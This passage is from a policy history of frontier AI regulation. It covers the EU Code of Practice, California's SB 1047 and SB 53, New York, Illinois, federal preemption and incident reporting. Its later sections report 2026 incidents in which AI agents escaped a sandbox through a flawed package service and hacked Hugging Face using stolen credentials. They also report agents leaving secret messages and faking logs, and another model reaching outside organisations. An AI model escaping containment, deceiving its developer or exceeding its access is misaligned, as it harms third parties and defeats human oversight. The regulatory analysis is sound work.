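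The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) was also less prescriptive in that it dropped key performance indicators. In earlier drafts, these had set out how to tell whether a company had kept each commitment. The chairs had spent much of their time on them, as they explained in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

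CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, still complained that the third draft kept burdensome outside risk assessments. The final text has ten commitments, and outside evaluation is no longer one of them but a rule in an appendix.

Most of the duty survived this apparent demotion. Under the rule, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators assess its model for systemic risk. It can skip this if the model is demonstrably as safe as one that has already passed, or if the signatory could not find an evaluator despite reasonable efforts. Evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict security rules. The signatory must give them adequate access, which can include the model's chain of thought, the numbers it computes internally, and the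 version with the fewest safeguards.

ARC had far less access than this when it tested GPT-4, so the researchers did well on that issue. But the exceptions and the undefined word "adequate" let a company avoid a thorough test. Developers often build a new model on an old one and could argue that the two are equally safe. Few organisations can do this kind of testing, so a company that starts looking late may be unable to find one.

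### Which risks every signatory must assess

The list of systemic risks changed more than the rule on evaluators. The first draft included large-scale discrimination alongside risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, the third draft moved risks to fundamental rights to a second category, which companies would consider only if they found such a risk. The drafters reasoned that a general-purpose model has many uses its developer can't foresee, so the companies that build products on it should be responsible for those harms.

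In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), politicians who had negotiated the Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary". They said this had never been the intention of their agreement.

The final text is a compromise. Every signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
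- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories must also consider wider risks, including those to public health, fundamental rights and democratic processes. A company therefore has to consider whether its model poses a systemic risk to fundamental rights, but may conclude that it does not.

Safety researchers would probably have chosen the same four risk categories as the Code, but they were not solely responsible for the list. OpenAI's December 2023 framework already tracked almost the same four, with "persuasion" in place of manipulation and "model autonomy" in place of loss of control. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so the Code required more on that subject than the company then wanted to do.

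### The chapter beside the companies' own frameworks

Signatories to the Code identify the risks, analyse them, and decide whether they are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, they add safeguards and repeat the process. Much of this comes from the if-then policies that METR and Anthropic introduced in 2023.

| Step in the Safety and Security chapter | Company frameworks before it |
|---|---|
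| Set tiers of risk and describe the safeguards for each | The same basic design |
| Estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | Not among the components METR had asked for |
| Run light tests throughout the model's life and a full assessment before release | Anthropic did full tests at fixed intervals, first of three months and then of six |
| Decide whether to go ahead based on whether the risks are acceptable | Companies promised to pause or delay, with exceptions |
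| Review the framework at least every 12 months and explain changes | Each company set its own timetable |
| Give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days | Companies owed no regulator a copy |

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Its right to an unredacted copy may be the most useful addition, because companies previously decided what outsiders could read.

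The chapter has the same central weakness as the company policies, since each signatory sets its own risk tiers and its own test of acceptable risk. Under the Code, signatories decide whether to develop, release and use a model based on whether its risks are acceptable, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Anthropic signed in 2025, and seven months later it dropped its own general promise to pause when it could not keep risks acceptable. Dropping that promise is compatible with the Code only if Anthropic can take its competitors into account when it defines "acceptable", and the Commission has not said whether it can.

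The Code also influenced the nonprofits' own work. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model policy for an imaginary developer, is based mainly on the Code, and to a lesser extent on existing company policies and California's SB 53. The Code had itself borrowed from METR's 2023 idea, and a new developer could now copy METR's template.

### Complaints about access and influence

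Industry groups found the Code too restrictive, while civil society and safety groups thought the drafters gave in to technology companies too often, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that large developers had privileged access to the drafting.

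Developers had meetings that other participants did not. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* notes that the organisers had scheduled a workshop for them in mid-October 2024, before the first draft. The organisers held more later. This is partly because the AI Act lets the AI Office invite providers to help draw up a code and gives civil society only a supporting role. There is also a practical reason to ask companies whether they can carry out a rule.

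In its press release, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the Commission emphasised how many people had taken part, crediting 13 independent experts and more than 1,000 stakeholders, including academics, safety experts and civil society groups. This is a weak answer to the campaigners, since a thousand people can send in comments while a few companies have longer conversations. Still, the companies did not get everything they wanted, most clearly on outside evaluation.

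Some nonprofits were happy with the process. Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded in 2016, joined all four working groups and says in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* that the final text reflects most of its recommendations. This claim is hard to check without comparing the nonprofit's submissions with those of other participants, many of whom probably asked for the same things.

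The suspicion that safety researchers had too much influence is also understandable, because the nine experts included several people known for work on extreme risks, and the four compulsory risks match that interest better than the concerns of civil rights groups. Three members of the European Parliament questioned the appointments in September 2024, but they were concerned about timing and the chairs' international expertise.

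In their closing statement, the chairs defended their choice by stressing that the Act's definition of systemic risk centres on dangers specific to the most advanced models. Much weaker models can produce biased decisions, but serious help with a biological weapon may require a frontier model. For the same reason, the chairs had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and wanted the Commission to keep the number from growing far beyond that. Their argument holds for many kinds of discrimination but is weaker for threats to democracy, which could grow as models become more persuasive.

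Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, who lead Parliament's group on the Act's implementation, eventually accepted the Code. They called it a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025).

### Who signed

The European Commission's (2025) list of signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and criticised the copyright rules as overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list.

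Meta refused to sign the Code but still had to meet the Act's requirements, and the Commission had warned that companies outside the Code might receive more requests for information. Most of the leading Western developers signed, which suggests that the experts had judged fairly well how much the companies would accept. It could also mean that the experts had asked for little beyond what the companies were already doing.

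### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, although providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Rules on how the Commission may test models itself took effect eight days later. They allow it to appoint independent experts and require companies to provide technical access, as Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) explains. Unlike Britain's institute, the AI Office therefore doesn't need a developer's consent to test a model.

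The European Commission's AI Office may lack the staff to make full use of its powers. The Code's chairs had recommended 100 people for its AI safety unit. Before the powers took effect, about 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

The Commission first used its powers in late August. Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented theft and monitored use, and how much access they gave outside evaluators. It had separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters interview, describes the 30 requests as about safety and gives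 a maximum fine of 7% of turnover. The maximum for general-purpose models is 3%, as Euractiv reports, and the 7% limit applies to banned uses of AI.

That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed.

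These requests put the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk on the fifth step of the adoption scale. The incidents also strengthen the case for the chairs' list. Loss of control, the most speculative of the four compulsory risks in 2025, was the subject of the law's first serious test a year later.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

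In a letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other nonprofits called on the Commission to go further and use the full range of measures, up to fines and withdrawal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties still depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them.

The Commission may first have to show that the Act covers the two incidents. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption applies to both because they occurred during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. The Code supports that reading, since Samwald and colleagues wrote that signatories should assess risks during development, before a model reaches the market. But the Code can't extend the Act, so if the lawyers are right, the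 Commission has little power over what happens before a model's release.

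## 2024 to 2026: from a vetoed California bill to state laws on frontier AI

The EU had a law on general-purpose models by 2024, but the US Congress had passed nothing comparable, so American nonprofits that wanted binding rules turned to state legislatures. California mattered most because it was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action, an economic policy advocacy group.

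### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill combined most of the ideas that researchers had proposed since 2020. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, as well as large fine-tuned versions of them. Developers would have had duties at three stages:

1. Before training, the developer secures the model against theft, makes sure it can shut everything down quickly, and adopts a written safety protocol. The protocol describes the tests the developer will run and the conditions for a shutdown.
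2. Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and testing, the developer assesses whether it could cause "critical harm". If there is an unreasonable risk of that, the developer may not release or use it.
3. From then on, the developer reports safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and hires an outside auditor every year.

Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting with little supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

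The ban in the second stage would have come close to writing an if-then commitment into law, except that a court would ultimately have decided which risks were unreasonable. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court could have compared the developer's protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. The legal standard could therefore have risen as the most careful companies improved their protocols.

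The bill would have required operators of very large computing clusters to identify any customer, American or foreign, who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. It defined these clusters by the same threshold as President Biden's 2023 order, 10²⁰ operations per second, so the drafters probably took the figure from there.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the bill would have let the attorney general seek up to 10% of the market cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The state could also have sued for damages. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved yearly updates to the compute thresholds.

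### Opposition and the veto

The state Senate passed the first version by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, but the technology industry then campaigned hard against the bill (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Opponents included OpenAI (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). In August Wiener amended the bill substantially in response to industry advice. He dropped a proposed state Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury, according to a summary by Bustamante for the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved it by 30 to 9. The changes did not satisfy the California Chamber of Commerce, whose president said that the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024).

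Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that it might have to act alone. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing. In a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

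Newsom's stated reasons probably explain only part of his veto of SB 1047. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold and also applies regardless of where people use a model. The two bills differ mainly in how much they require of developers.

### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked for advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. The group published its findings in June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

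The report recommended "trust but verify". Companies would choose their own safety practices, because they hold much of the relevant expertise, and disclose the evidence behind them. Outsiders would then check those disclosures. Wiener already had a new bill, SB 53, which at first dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025 he expanded it to include the report's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

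Two of the report's main recommendations, more transparency about safety practices and a system for reporting incidents, became requirements in the July version of SB 53. Legislators also included a third, outside verification, by requiring annual independent audits from 2030, but they deleted that requirement before the final vote, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. The report also supported whistleblower protections, which Wiener's bill had included before the report came out.

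Wiener's SB 1047 had already contained all four measures, so the report's contribution was probably more political than technical. It gave Newsom a recommendation from his own experts for some of the less demanding parts of a bill he had rejected. Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, joined by the Secure AI Project, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature (2025).

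### How SB 53 works

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The National Law Review notes that the state's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year but can only recommend changes.

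The California statute, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets and assesses its risk thresholds and how it uses national and international standards.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the kinds of output it produces.

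**Risks from internal use.** Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another schedule they specify. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* explains that catastrophic risk means the potential to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, through weapons, serious crimes or loss of control. The office also receives reports of safety incidents.

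A developer may not silence or punish certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

**Penalties.** The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to ZwillGen (2025), a law firm.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
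|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | The developer decides what to promise, then must keep to it |
| Dangerous models | No release or ordinary use if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down its models | No such duty |
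| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Cloud customers | Identity checks on the largest | None |
| Whistleblowers | Employees in general, including some contractors and advisers | A narrower group of employees |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
| New state body | Board of Frontier Models | None with power over developers |

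Wiener gave up SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, the provision that could have stopped a company from doing something profitable. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, but the company can publish a weaker one if the framework becomes inconvenient. The penalties are also small for a company that spends billions of dollars on training.

Because SB 53 doesn't require audits, the state must largely trust companies to comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter AI rules, but its description of the law is accurate on this point. The paper also quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

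### The first year of SB 53

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to putting the law into practice. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, had also co-written the 2025 report. Several of the people assessing SB 53 had therefore helped design the approach behind it.

They present the law mainly as a way to gather evidence. Regulating AI too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure lets a state learn what companies are doing before it decides what to require.

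The guide treats some basic questions as open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. It says California needs more capacity to evaluate models, must make sure companies give the government enough information about serious incidents, and should prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step", which seems fair, but their list of unfinished work includes most of what verification would require.

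### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. An early text, the New York Legislature's *A. 6453*, would have required large developers to adopt and publish a safety protocol before deploying a frontier model, and to keep an unredacted copy for five years after the model was withdrawn. Like SB 1047, the bill would also have banned deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53, and the final law omits the ban.

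Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed almost unanimously in May 2026 (CBS News, *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*) and was signed by Governor JB Pritzker on 6 July. It is based largely on the California and New York laws, but is the first of the three to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

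One of the main provisions Wiener gave up in California became law in Illinois less than a year later. No state has revived the ban on release.

### Do the laws only require what companies already did?

Karnofsky says from experience that AI laws mostly require what leading companies were already doing. He is right about SB 53's publication requirements, since the leading developers published frameworks and system cards before any state required them. Anthropic also proposed rules closely resembling SB 53's, under which covered companies would publish a framework, publish a system card for each new model, and certify that they were complying.

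The claim is weaker for the rest of the law. Before SB 53, a company could ignore its own framework without legal risk, and it had no general duty to send a state government its assessments of models it used only internally. Some developers had no framework at all, though SB 53 may not apply to all of them. Illinois's audits go further beyond existing practice, because outside reviews of companies' safety work had been occasional and happened only when a company invited them.

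The bills that became law are also not a random sample. SB 1047 would have required much more than companies were doing, and it was vetoed after they lobbied against it. The pattern Karnofsky observed may therefore reflect what the industry would tolerate as much as what legislators wanted.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Companies that disliked state rules could also ask the federal government to override them, which is called preemption. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new preemption language by November.

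President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement suggesting that federal rules already override some state AI laws.

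The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). No court has settled the question. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's broader AI law, but Colorado replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled. Federal pressure can therefore affect state laws even if the legal theory behind it is wrong.

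The most serious attempt in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June 2026 draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, narrowed preemption to the catastrophic risks the bill covers. Trahan's office says this change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group.

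The July version still targeted the three state laws, SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, according to the official *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. In return, the bill would create stronger federal duties than California's, including annual audits and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. This would restore a legal power to stop a dangerous model, though a narrower one than SB 1047's ban because the government would have to make a finding first.

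On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary that calls for "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that protect people more than federal law does. This might preserve some state provisions, but someone would have to decide which laws count as more protective.

According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. At the end of November, no federal statute overrode the state laws on frontier AI, and Democrats were due to take control of the House in January 2027.

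## 2020 to 2026: reporting AI incidents to governments

The state laws also addressed the sharing of information about AI incidents, which Brundage and colleagues had proposed in 2020 as a voluntary practice among companies. Incident reporting means telling an authority about harm or near-harm involving an AI system. Several of the people who developed the idea modeled it on civil aviation.

### The aviation model

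In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's crew did not know about the incident.

In 1976 the US government started the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects near misses and mistakes from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA runs it because crews did not trust the aviation regulator, which can suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days. Airlines must immediately report accidents to a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates but can't punish anyone.

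Anyone designing an incident reporting system for AI first has to decide what counts as an incident. A model's harmful output can be harder to recognise than a plane crash because it may look like any other output. Near misses are more common than disasters and just as instructive, but outsiders rarely hear about them. Compulsory reporting brings in embarrassing cases that companies would otherwise keep quiet, although companies may disclose as little as the law allows. People tend to be more candid with a neutral body than with a regulator that can fine them. Confidentiality also encourages candour, but other developers then learn nothing unless someone publishes the lessons.

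### From a public database to proposed duties

Partnership on AI launched the AI Incident Database in November 2020 with more than 1,000 reports, mostly news stories. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes the database. It accepts cases of near-harm as well as harm, and anyone can submit one. Because it relies on public sources, it cannot include incidents that companies keep private.

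Three proposals in 2024 were intended to bring out that private information. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Lee Dixon and Frase, 2024) drew on transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. It proposed requiring organisations to report certain serious incidents, letting them report others voluntarily, and giving members of the public, journalists and watchdogs their own channel. It also suggested an independent agency to investigate incidents.

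*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report incidents and also share information about dangerous capabilities and safeguards, preferably before anything went wrong. Governments, other companies and some civil society groups would receive this information.

In June 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made a more modest proposal. *AI incident reporting* (Shaffer Shane, 2024) recommended that the government start with incidents in its own use of AI in public services, ask regulators where the worst gaps were, and build a central team to monitor and respond to incidents.

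### What the laws require

The EU and California now have binding duties, and New York's begins in January 2027.

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline | Recipient | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
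| EU Code of Practice (signatories) | Serious incidents, with serious cybersecurity breaches listed separately | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As for Article 55 | Since August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious incidents | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | National market surveillance authorities | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
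| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour duty, a suitable authority such as the police | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | From January 2027 |

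Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Latham & Watkins notes that the Commission published draft guidance on this definition in 2025. Article 73 applies to little so far because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

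California's definition, reproduced by AGORA, has four categories:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk, such as one of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

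The first category is oddly narrow. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have to tell California only if someone was hurt as a result.

New York uses California's definition because Governor Hochul opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). But New York's developers will have less time to report. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting*, they have 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. Large developers will pay for the office that receives the reports, and failing to report can cost them up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Illinois, whose law mostly takes effect on the same day, also uses California's definition.

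These laws include parts of CSET's hybrid. California and New York both let the public report incidents, and California encourages developers to report incidents involving less powerful models. But none of the laws creates an independent investigator or promises leniency to a company that reports its own mistake. The rules also leave out most near misses. The fourth category can cover an event in which nobody was hurt, but only if the model used deception. Signatories to the EU Code give data on near misses as background in reports on serious incidents, but a near miss alone does not require a report.

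California and New York exempt the reports from public records laws, and other developers will learn little from them. California must publish anonymised, aggregated information from January 2027, and New York a year later. An earlier version of SB 53 sent reports to the attorney general, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The switch to an emergency agency resembles the decision to have NASA collect pilots' reports, but the attorney general can still sue developers and may see what they file.

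The EU Code requires much more detail than California does. Under the Code, a company must describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, update an unresolved report at least every four weeks, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use.

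### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The sandbox's only connection to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to spread through OpenAI's research network until they reached a computer with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test and broke into its systems, using stolen credentials among other methods.

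Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the company told the police before it knew whose models were responsible. It announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but gave no dates in the statement KQED reports.

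**California.** At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the local news site Mission Local. The first three categories clearly didn't apply, since nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth is much closer. Soon after the attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through its elements:

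- *Deception of the developer.* They thought this was arguable but did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, so the attack probably meets this test.
- *Not part of an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.* KQED treats the attack as exempt because it began in a safety test. Arnold and Llerena point out that the test was designed to measure hacking on a set task, and as far as they knew nobody had planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better.
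- *A materially increased catastrophic risk.* They considered this the hardest to satisfy, because the harm was small and a long way from mass casualties.

The last point is still debatable, because the statute's list of catastrophic risks includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both on a small scale. A different official could have decided that the attack was reportable. OpenAI would then have had to report it by 5 August at the latest, 15 days after its public statement. But a report with only the minimum contents California requires would have contained less information than OpenAI had already made public.

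**New York and Illinois.** Neither law was in force. Since both use California's definition, the same doubts would have arisen.

In the EU, Article 73 did not apply because OpenAI was not supplying a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants. Under Article 55 alone, whether OpenAI had to report the breach depends on whether it caused serious harm to property or violated rights such as data protection. KQED reported that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customers' data. The Code is clearer because its five-day deadline covers serious breaches, including cyberattacks. OpenAI had signed the Code and knew by 21 July that its models were involved, so an initial report would have been due by 26 July. Accounts of OpenAI's exchange with the AI Office do not mention such a report, and the Act's exemption for research might remove the duty to make one.

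### Earlier warnings and broader definitions

In all of these systems, the public depended mainly on the victim noticing the attack and on OpenAI choosing to explain it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar escapes, none of which triggered California's law. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident from May in which agents hijacked a German website.

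OpenAI has also acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, well before the attack on Hugging Face. A report at that time might have led someone to ask whether it was safe to continue the tests. This is the main argument for requiring companies to report near misses, and it is stronger than the complaint that California received no report in August about an incident already in the news.

An early State Senate version of New York's bill had a wider definition, close to the one in SB 1047. It included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, and the critical failure of technical controls. Both describe the escape well. But the event also had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, so a company could have made much the same argument as under SB 53. Scott Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress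 partly on his AI record when he said so, but SB 1047's text supports his claim better than SB 53's would.

California's emergency office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That limit is reasonable, since an agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss a serious one, but it doesn't justify leaving out an attack by models that had escaped from their developer.

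Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers send brief reports about a wide range of surprises, such as unexpected hacking ability or a failed safeguard, and detailed reports only about the worst cases. If reporting quickly would interfere with fixing the problem, developers could send a short notice first and the details later. They also want officials to have the power to investigate, because many important facts emerge only after someone asks. In this case, those would include how difficult the sandbox was to escape and how long OpenAI took to notice.

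The outside investigation answered some of these questions, but it also shows how needing a company's permission can limit what investigators cover. METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated or fixed the problem.

New York's financial regulator has broad power to write rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the state may be able to improve incident reporting without a new statute. The regulator could perhaps require fuller reports, but it probably could not replace the definition that legislators chose. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53.

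### What came from older law

AI policy groups deserve little credit for Article 73 of the EU AI Act. The Commission's first draft of the Act, in April 2021, already required providers to report serious incidents within 15 days. The final limits of 15, 10 and 2 days match those in the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which sets the two-day limit for serious threats to public health. The article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*, also requires national authorities to act within seven days under the EU's general product surveillance law.

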